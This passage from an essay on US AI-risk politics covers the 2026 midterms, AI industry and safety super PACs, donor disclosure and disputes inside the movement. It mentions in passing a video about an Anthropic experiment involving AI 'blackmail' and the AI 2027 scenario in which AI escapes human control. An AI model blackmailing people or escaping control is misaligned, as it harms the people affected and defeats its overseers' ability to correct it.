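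Other countries took longer to divide by party over climate policy. Britain's Climate Change Act passed the House of Commons in 2008 by 463 votes to 3, and the Conservatives did not promise to repeal it until 2025. That gave ministers 17 years of fairly steady policy, which would be a very good result for AI policy.

### Where AI stands

AI looks vulnerable to the same process. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that people rely on party signals when a subject is too technical for them to judge. Few voters can judge whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers, and most churches have no settled doctrine on the question.

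Republican and Democratic voters felt much the same about AI in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use, though Republicans had been clearly more worried a few years earlier. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Trust differed more. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a gap that probably had more to do with who was president than with AI.

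A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that three people were more concerned than excited about AI for every one who was more excited, with negligible differences between the parties. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reported the same agreement between parties that month. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) reported an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought both Trump's administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

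Voters have divided more over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community. That gap is already wider than the one in climate worry in 2000, though the questions are too different for an exact comparison.

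| Opinion | Year | Democrats' lead over Republicans (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Worries a great deal about climate change | 2000 | 14 |
| Worries a great deal about climate change | 2017 | 49 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2025 | 1 |
| Wants AI safety rules even if development slows | 2025 | 9 |
| Opposes a data centre in own community | 2026 | 24 |

Voters could also divide over China. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they disagreed about whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). A Republican can therefore accept the whole argument about extinction and still oppose a pause. Campaigners who want a treaty can reply that it would bind China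 too, but they also have to explain how anyone would enforce it.

Politicians had crossed party lines on AI several times by the end of 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit advanced systems for government testing before release. In October the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton and Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

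Few voters read open letters, so the signatures of Bannon and Beck probably helped Republican politicians more, because they could point to well-known Trump allies if anyone called the idea left-wing. Bannon and Sanders agree about very little else, but both present AI as something that a few billionaires are forcing on ordinary people. That gives populists in either party a reason to oppose AI companies without copying the other side.

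Trump has pulled his party the other way. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. During the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also defended data centres, telling Americans they could do without them if they wanted to live in "squalor". A president's position is about the strongest cue a party can give its voters, yet half of Republicans still opposed a local data centre in August 2026.

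By autumn 2026, voters had not settled on which party to trust with AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge in mid-September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. In one poll that a LessWrong commenter cited, 22% sided with the Democrats on AI, 23% sided with the Republicans, and 51% saw no difference or didn't care, compared with only about 20% on immigration, crime, abortion and the environment. Voters who see no difference between the parties have no party cue to follow yet, so whichever party's leaders talk more about AI in the next two years could shape what millions of people think.

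### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that they took seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54 of the 100, and that the Associated Press expected them to finish with about 255 of the 435 House seats. The same day, voters in 40 of 41 local contests chose to restrict data centres or similar projects.

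Many Democrats campaigned against technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used voters' unease about data centres to beat Republican incumbents. Manny Rutinel, who had promoted AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, won a seat in Congress with a campaign centred on it. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, called the results an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in American politics, and Senator Ed Markey promised that technology executives would face many subpoenas.

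AI probably did not decide the election. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found it came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. But an exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). These results are compatible, because a position can be popular without deciding many votes. The ballot measures were also narrower than they sound. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 were in Ohio, and that some were outright bans while others only changed planning rules.

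In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed a local data centre planned to vote for a Democrat for the House, compared with 25% for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that the issue won votes for Democrats. The link could also reflect partisan sorting, in which some people who already planned to vote Democratic turned against data centres because their candidate did. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

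Most of these voters weren't worried about extinction either. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A Democratic Congress that acts on these voters' concerns might pass laws on water and electricity. If it did take up superintelligence, Republicans would hear about the subject from the people who had just beaten them by attacking "AI billionaires", often in speeches that also covered taxes and unions.

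The result also gives Republicans a reason to change their position. Many of their candidates had distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction before the election. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and her colleagues afterwards that the slogan "beat China" had not worked where the party needed it. If Republicans decide that loyalty to the AI industry lost them seats, they could compete with Democrats to be tough on it, and partisan sorting might stop early. Some will prefer to blame the economy or Trump, and Buchanan's figures partly support that explanation.

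### Whom to work with before 2028

The new Congress can pass few laws without Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 54 Democrats need six Republicans to join them. Trump can then veto the bill. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," he said after the election, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), though he added that he was open to good ideas. To override him, Democrats would need 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republicans in the House.

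These numbers support non-partisan campaigning, in which campaigners brief both parties, praise anyone who helps and try to find Republicans to speak to Republican voters. Merkley and Stecula's evidence suggests that another warning from a Republican senator would help far more than another from a Democrat, which might even do harm. A law passed with votes from both parties is also more likely to survive the next election. But a non-partisan group can achieve nothing if one party's leader refuses to act. It may also feel obliged to criticise both parties equally when they have not behaved equally, which gives the politicians who took risks for it little reason to do so again.

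Other campaigners would work through whichever party will act. In Congress this now mostly means the Democrats, who can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without Republican votes. They may also be able to put small provisions into spending bills that Trump needs. For someone who believes Coxon's dates, this is better than waiting for Republicans to change their minds. In Florida it could mean working with the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who has called for state rules on AI. But the approach isn't durable if campaigners commit permanently to one party. The climate laws of 2022, for example, lasted about three years in their original form.

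Campaigners can't fully control which party speaks first. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that members' statements about the climate shifted with news stories and outside events, for better and for worse. The next break-in by AI agents will probably produce a burst of speeches too. A group that already knows a few Republicans who are ready to comment that day could do more to prevent partisan sorting than one that starts looking for them afterwards.

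Others want to contest the 2028 presidential primaries in both parties. Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, points out that Trump can't run again, so both nominations will be open. He expects nearly every candidate to sound cautious about AI in the general election because voters dislike AI, so campaigners have to identify the sincere ones earlier. He also thinks a president could slow AI development without Congress, and that superintelligence may well arrive during the 2029 to 2033 term. If he is right about the date, it matters less that a later president could reverse the policy.

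Commenters on Herd's essay thought he overestimated how much voters care about AI. One argued that AI would decide few primary votes, and that presidents learn to ignore groups who each think their own cause is the most important. Herd agreed that AI is not a leading concern now but said that opinion can change very quickly, as it did just before the COVID lockdowns. Another commenter said that a president who came to believe AI could kill his own family would act even if voters didn't care.

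Suitable candidates are also scarce. One commenter went through the favourites on a prediction market. Vice-President Vance has read *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI escapes human control, but has tended to dismiss safety concerns. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, wants to stop all new data centres until Congress passes a long list of laws, but regards AI as a bubble. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had said almost nothing on the subject, and his hostility to China's government suggests he would prefer to slow China by restricting its chip supply. None of the three seems an obvious choice to negotiate a treaty on superintelligence. Campaigners have some time to change these candidates' minds, which the commenter thought more likely to work than finding an unknown candidate.

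The need for a treaty is a good reason to take the Republican primary seriously. A Democratic president would need Republican senators to ratify a treaty, while a Republican president could probably win over most Democrats and some of his own party. Reagan's treaty on medium-range missiles passed the Senate by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. The arms treaty that Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed in 1979 never came to a vote, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a major reason. If a Republican nominee is openly hostile to a slowdown, the most campaigners may get is an executive agreement from a Democratic president, which her successor could leave as Trump left the Paris climate agreement.

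If a Republican campaigns on AI risk in a primary and loses as badly as Inglis did, other Republicans will learn to avoid the subject.

### The Anti-Saloon League

The Anti-Saloon League is a successful model for campaigners who don't want to choose a party. It was founded in Ohio in 1893 to close America's bars, and it went on to win a national ban on alcohol. The Prohibition Party had been running its own candidates since 1872 and never won much more than 2% of the vote for president. The League ran no candidates of its own. It asked each candidate how he would vote on alcohol and told its supporters to back whoever gave the better answer, regardless of his party, his other opinions or whether he drank.

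Its leading strategist, Wayne Wheeler, said that he did it "the way the bosses do it, with minorities". In a race that one candidate would win by 52% to 48%, suppose that 3% of all voters change sides. The result becomes

52 − 3 = 49 and 48 + 3 = 51.

If 3% of voters switch from the leading candidate to the other, a 52 to 48 lead becomes a 49 to 51 loss. The margin moves by six points, twice the share of voters who switched, because each of them takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If they stayed home instead, the first candidate would still win by 49 to 48.

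The bloc has to be larger than 3% of the electorate, because members who already support the weaker candidate can't switch to him. If members lean the same way as everyone else, 52% of them start with the leader, so the League needs a bloc of about 5.8% of the electorate to move 3% (3 ÷ 0.52). To change the result, it needs to move only slightly more than 2%, which takes a bloc of just under 4%.

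In 1905 the League showed Ohio's politicians that it could do this. After Myron Herrick, the Republican governor, weakened one of its bills, the League held hundreds of meetings against him and backed his Democratic opponent, who opposed saloons. Herrick lost by about 43,000 votes, while the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor won. Herrick was also unpopular for other reasons, but the split result gave politicians good reason to take the League's threats seriously.

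The League's later victories met both of the tests that AI campaigners face at home. Congress overrode a Republican president, William Howard Taft, to pass its 1913 law against shipping alcohol into dry states, and a Democrat, Woodrow Wilson, to pass the 1919 law enforcing national Prohibition. In the 1917 House vote on the constitutional amendment, 141 Democrats and 137 Republicans voted in favor, about 69% of each party's members who voted. The war also helped, since many brewers were of German descent, and so did a new income tax, which had made the government less dependent on taxing alcohol.

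AI campaigners don't have a bloc like this yet. If Buchanan's 1% all switched from the leader to his opponent, a 52 to 48 race would finish 51 to 49. That would change the result only in very close elections, and some of the 1% may want faster AI development. A primary is easier to influence. Suppose 3,000 of a district's 300,000 November voters, or 1%, care most about AI. If 1,500 of them vote in a primary with a total turnout of 60,000, they make up 2.5% of the voters.

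The League also had Protestant churches, which gave it money, meeting places and lists of members in almost every town. A politician could believe its threats because he knew the congregations. PauseAI gained only a few hundred volunteers even in its best reported week. Many of its supporters would find it hard to vote for a candidate who wants a halt to AI if they dislike his positions on abortion or immigration. Partisan sorting adds to the difficulty, because a bloc whose members nearly all belong to one party can't credibly threaten to join the other.

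The League's record after 1920 is much less encouraging. It had won politicians' votes without changing what they believed. Warren Harding voted for Prohibition as a senator and then served whisky in the White House. Congress never paid for enough agents to enforce the law. Similarly, legislators who voted for a halt on AI only to avoid losing 3% of the vote could have little interest in paying for inspectors and be open to exempting any company that asked.

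Wheeler and his colleagues at the League also fought every attempt to allow weak beer, a compromise that might have saved the rest of the enforcement law. The law banned anything above 0.5% alcohol, which surprised some supporters who had expected to keep beer. The League's opponents meanwhile built their own organisations across party lines. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican who had once supported Prohibition, led the best known of these and recruited more than a million women, by her group's count, to campaign for repeal.

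By 1928 the Anti-Saloon League had largely given up its method of backing candidates from either party who supported Prohibition. That year the Democrats nominated Al Smith, a Catholic who wanted to relax Prohibition, and the League campaigned for the Republican, Herbert Hoover. Hoover won easily, which looked like another victory for the League. But four years later, in the Depression, the Democrats promised repeal and won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The League had few allies left among them, and Prohibition ended in December 1933.

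## How opponents organise and spend in response

The brewers who fought the Anti-Saloon League knew how much money they would lose if it won. Most drinkers had far less at stake and didn't organise until Prohibition was law. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few companies with a lot to lose organise more easily than millions of people with a little to gain, even if the millions would gain more in total.

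Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety law would cost five AI companies $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million Americans. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. But if one company can cut the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points with $5 million of lobbying, it saves $20 million on average, so it will lobby even if the other four contribute nothing. A citizen won't give up an afternoon to campaign for a $10 benefit, which she gets anyway if other people get the law passed.

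Someone who expects AI to kill her has much more than $10 at stake, but Olson's free-rider problem still applies. Her own letter or donation barely changes the odds, and if others get a law passed, she survives whether or not she helped.

He allowed for exceptions, such as a group with one member who is rich enough and cares enough to pay for everybody. The political scientist Jack Walker found in the 1980s that most American citizens' groups had started with money from wealthy individuals, foundations or other patrons. AI safety started the same way, so opponents can easily call it a rich man's project.

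Company lobbying of this kind is counter-mobilisation, not backlash. Campaigners can respond to backlash among voters by changing their message or methods, but doing so won't stop a company from defending its profits. In 2026 campaigners faced a great deal of counter-mobilisation and little sign of backlash. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

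### From SB 1047 to Leading the Future

The first big fight between safety groups and the industry was over California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required more than the annual reports in Soares's summary. Anyone who spent over $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers whose models caused a catastrophe. Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill.

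OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. So did some people with no obvious financial stake, including academics who feared for open research and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. Some opponents told start-up founders that the bill could send them to prison. An early version included criminal penalties for developers who knowingly lied to the state, but the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, later removed them. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and ignored how people would use them.

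The veto protected companies in only one state. Companies would find it easier to have Congress override all state AI laws at once, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by one vote that included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, but Republican governors, child safety groups and Steve Bannon all objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

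Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. President Trump's order in December achieved part of their aim without Congress by directing court challenges to state laws and threatening to withhold broadband money from states, but a president can't repeal a state's law himself. In 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He publicly defied the White House for months and still won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

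Leading the Future appeared in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. Its founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC network that Andreessen Horowitz had already funded. According to The Argument, Fairshake either ran ads against candidates who opposed cryptocurrency or supported those candidates' opponents. In 2024 it spent heavily against three candidates who went on to lose: Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio ($40 million), Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California ($10 million), and Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York ($2 million).

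This method depends on making lawmakers fear that they could be the next target, because no network can afford to attack them all. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against its main target in 2026. At that price, the $54 million it reportedly spent in the whole election would pay for fewer than seven campaigns, and Congress has 535 members. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thought the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

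Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, launched Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. In June 2026 activists started Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC with the same purpose.

### How much of this safety campaigners provoked

Some of the opposition was clearly a response to safety advocacy. Companies would not have fought SB 1047 if safety groups had not sponsored it. Leading the Future also chose the author of a safety law as its first target. It spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and about 29% of that went on defeating him.

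Opponents of AI regulation would probably have spent most of this money even without safety campaigners, who mainly affected where it went. The cryptocurrency industry built Fairshake without facing any campaign about extinction risk. State legislators also introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, mostly on subjects such as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots. A company that has to follow dozens of different state laws would want a single national one whether or not anyone campaigned on extinction risk. The timing fits too, since Leading the Future started nearly a year after the veto of SB 1047 but only weeks after Congress failed to block state AI laws.

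Asking for little didn't protect anyone. The New York law that made its author a target is a reporting law, much like SB 53. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, but it has no bill close to passing, so a super PAC has little to attack. Companies have good reason to consider both what a proposal would cost them and how likely it is to pass. Suppose a halt would destroy half of Anthropic's $1.7 trillion value and has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming law. The expected loss to that company's investors alone is

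$1.7 trillion × 0.5 × 0.001 = $850 million.

That is nearly 16 times what Leading the Future spent in 2026. Investors wouldn't spend that much, because each would prefer that the others pay, and some might accept a halt that also applied to their rivals. Still, campaigners who make a halt look possible can expect much more opposition than a reporting law has met so far.

### The Bores race

New York's 12th congressional district covers much of Manhattan and reliably elects Democrats, so the June 2026 Democratic primary effectively decided who would represent it. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future's ads attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, and said little about the RAISE Act.

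Reports of spending for and against Bores differ partly because they count different groups. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all the pro-safety super PACs that supported him. Sledge's analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) puts the two main networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would leave about $13 million for Public First. On any of these counts, AI groups spent at least $3 supporting Bores for every $2 opposing him, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

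Leading the Future set out to keep Bores out of Congress, and he did not get in, so legislators elsewhere may conclude that writing a safety law is dangerous. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation. Fortune concluded that neither side had won. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told the magazine that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

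Bores lost, but Nathan Calvin of Encode thought Leading the Future's attack had helped him by provoking a backlash that brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin also took the network's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused the defeat. When Axios asked about the result, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support national rules with "strong and smart guardrails". Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to AI.

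Calvin and Bores naturally want the defeat to look like progress, and one race can't show whether they are right. If Bores did rise in the polls, $19 million of advertising in his favour could explain it just as well as anger at the attacks could. Perhaps neither network had much effect. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who endorsed him, and local endorsements can matter a lot in a primary.

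The race's effect on Leading the Future's donors is easier to see. Greg Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after heavy criticism from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments, but it spent $54 million and had about $20 million left, which together make little more than half that amount. Employees may therefore have done more to weaken the network than the super PACs that opposed it.

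### What the money bought in November

After New York, both networks largely avoided close general elections. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found that 72% of the money went to competitive races, but that figure includes primaries and cryptocurrency money, $64 million of which went to the Ohio Senate race alone.

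NDTV Profit reported that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, for a combined total of more than $117 million. White found only $79 million from all AI super PACs, across 68 seats in Congress. The most likely reason for the gap is that White counted only money spent for or against candidates for Congress, while the larger figures also include state races, gifts to other committees and running costs. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. It spent about $37 million on the primaries and the general election, including roughly $10 million on the general election, which leaves about $17 million for everything else.

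Both sides claimed success. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48, with two races still uncalled. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which is hard to reconcile with a win rate of at least 85% for the industry's main super PAC.

The win rates are misleading because a group can raise its own by supporting people who were going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed 86 winners in 93 races. When White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were, Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. (White's count comes to 84 of 92, slightly different from Fairshake's.)

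| Group and races | Candidates or races won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, all races (its own count) | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Fairshake, favourites | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Fairshake, competitive races | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Leading the Future, all candidates | 41 to 43 of 48 | 85–90% |
| Public First, all candidates | 10 of 17 | 59% |

Leading the Future also gave to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning and the other eight had a 50% chance. If its money had no effect at all, it should expect

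(40 × 0.97) + (8 × 0.5) = 42.8 winners.

Those odds are invented, but they show that the network might have had a win rate of nearly 90% without spending anything. A fair test would compare each candidate's result with their odds before the spending. It would also treat primaries separately, because a safe seat can have a close primary. For example, Public First spent over $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, survive a primary challenge from the left in March, after which she was almost certain to win in November.

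Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. It and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million ($4.1 million by some reports) supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The network also spent over $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. Guardrails Alliance had spent against both.

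These candidates were all Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so their defeats are weak evidence about the politics of AI. Public First's Republican candidates faced the same disadvantage. White reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the group spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a primary in Alabama, but he lost in November even though the legislature had redrawn the district to favour his party. Public First did better with Democrats such as Manny Rutinel. It spent $600,000 attacking his Republican opponent.

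The networks' spending sometimes cancelled out. In March, Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman with a fraud conviction, lost an Illinois primary in which Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent over $1 million supporting him and Public First's spent about $1 million opposing him, according to Fortune (2026).

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that he will vote as his donors would like. Donalds accepted Leading the Future's help and then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal safeguards and has said AI "could also destroy our kids". Public First could be more confident about some of its winners, because they had already written AI laws. One of them, Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, will now sit in Congress.

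Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects lawmakers to fear their voters more than pro-AI spending. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. But people readily agree that a subject matters when a pollster names it, and Buchanan found that only 1% gave AI as a reason for their vote. Lawmakers who notice this difference could still fear a super PAC.

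Opponents of regulation also need fewer wins, because a bill must pass every stage and they only have to stop it at one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted at this after the election when he mentioned the 60 votes needed in the Senate. The network lost most of its close races, but it may still have enough allies to block or weaken a law, and it plans to spend again in 2028.

### Who pays for the campaign against AI risk

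Opponents also accuse wealthy donors of manufacturing the fear of AI. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI and has since launched his own super PAC, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Eastman (2026) made the same accusation about September's protests in San Francisco in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Matching T-shirts suggest that somebody organised a protest, but the protesters may still be sincere. Other opponents say that safety groups want rules that would favour Anthropic.

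Some of the claims behind the accusation are true. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, were among the movement's most influential donors and were also early investors in Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections. Even so, a gift that pays for lobbying or research can free other donors' money for elections.

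Donors also pay for some of the videos that warn about AI. Besides ControlAI's paid collaborations, the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Sensational titles are a better reason to distrust a video than its funding. Drew Spartz, a speaker at the fellowship's closing event, said a video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then drew 10 million views.

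If donors did set out to manufacture a fear of extinction, they have had very little success. People still rank extinction last among their worries about AI, and they seem most worried about the things these donors have spent least on. Sponsors don't always control what video makers say. Hank Green, whose science channel made a paid video with ControlAI, said he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". Yudkowsky was also making the extinction argument long before Anthropic existed.

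The claim that regulation would help Anthropic is more plausible for some rules than others. A law with high fixed costs can protect big companies from small competitors, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act put most of their duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic. The accusation makes little sense against PauseAI, because the halt it wants would hurt Anthropic badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that advocates were raising the alarm to help AI companies, but he thought many of them were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. If he is right, donors' money has made the movement milder, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

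Rich donors fund the other side too. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues, while Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. If large donations proved that a cause was insincere, they would discredit Leading the Future as well. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, said the money on both sides had led policymakers to treat AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, when they should be paying more attention to AI's effects on civil rights.

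Funding affects how much weight a listener should give to agreement between groups. If one foundation funds 20 organisations that all warn of extinction, a senator who treats them as 20 independent opinions is double-counting, as campaigners can when they treat their colleagues' opinions as independent. She can correct for this only if she knows who funds the organisations.

American law requires only partial disclosure of who funds political groups. Super PACs must name their donors, but many nonprofits need not, and a super PAC that receives money from a nonprofit may name only the nonprofit. Leading the Future has moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group has complained that this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If a protest group has one large anonymous donor, critics can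 suggest that the donor is a rival AI company or a foreign government. Even if the group has done nothing wrong, its organisers can't refute this without breaking their promise of anonymity.

If every advocacy group on both sides published its large donors, the conditions on their gifts and their shares in AI companies, outsiders could check whether groups with Anthropic money are more likely than other groups to oppose rules that would hurt Anthropic. They could also see whether sponsors approved video scripts. Disclosure would settle much of the argument about who influences whom, though it would not show whether AI could kill everyone.

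Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced violence. An OpenAI engineer who gives $200 to PauseAI might reasonably worry about his job, and his gift is too small to give him control over the movement. Groups could keep small donors private and name everyone who gives more than, say, $10,000. If a large donor insists on secrecy, an outside auditor could at least confirm that he doesn't work for an AI company or own shares in one.

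## Disputes and alliances inside the movement

Groups with almost the same goals would still quarrel even if every donor's name were public. Someone who hopes to halt AI may have one free evening a week and a few hundred dollars to give. PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI can all compete for that time and money, whereas OpenAI can't. The sociologists Mayer Zald and John McCarthy predicted in 1980 that movement organisations with similar goals would clash more as money and volunteers became scarcer. Grassroots AI groups have little money and few volunteers.

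Outsiders also judge each group by what the others do. PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations with different leaders, but when PauseAI appealed for money on LessWrong in 2026, one reader refused to donate while the two shared a name. The reader objected to posts by PauseAI US's director, which they considered unfair personal attacks. Another reader found much to like in her posts.

Groups can also undermine each other's tactics. Suppose a blockade brings Stop AI five new members but puts 20 people off joining PauseAI. Stop AI has grown, but the movement is 15 people smaller than it would have been without the blockade. Stop AI's members could complain in turn that polite marches let a company look tolerant while it carries on as before. An ally's mistake is harder to forgive for someone who thinks it could help to kill everyone.

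### Working for Anthropic

People who fear superintelligence have argued for years about whether to help the companies that are building it. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI's vacancies off its job board. The charity kept listing some of OpenAI's safety and security jobs. Anthropic is a harder case because its founders say they also fear superintelligence.

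The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 to work on the character of its models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future, and his worry extended to Anthropic's own work. He joined because he thought he could do more good inside the company. On this view, someone will build these systems anyway, so it is better if some of the people building them are frightened of them.

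Coxon came to the opposite conclusion and left. Similarly, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, said in a survey of AI safety experts quoted by Transformer that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. Each safety-minded recruit also makes Anthropic look more responsible, and a senator may doubt that the company is very dangerous if the people warning about it keep taking jobs there.

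An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides would have to settle. Suppose Anthropic has a 25% chance of building superintelligence first, and one researcher's work there cuts the chance that its system kills everyone by 0.2 percentage points. She has lowered the overall risk by

0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 percentage points.

If she also helps Anthropic sell better models, rivals may hurry to catch up. If that raises the overall risk by more than 0.05 points, she has done harm. Nobody can measure either effect, so two honest people can disagree about whether taking the job is admirable or disgraceful.

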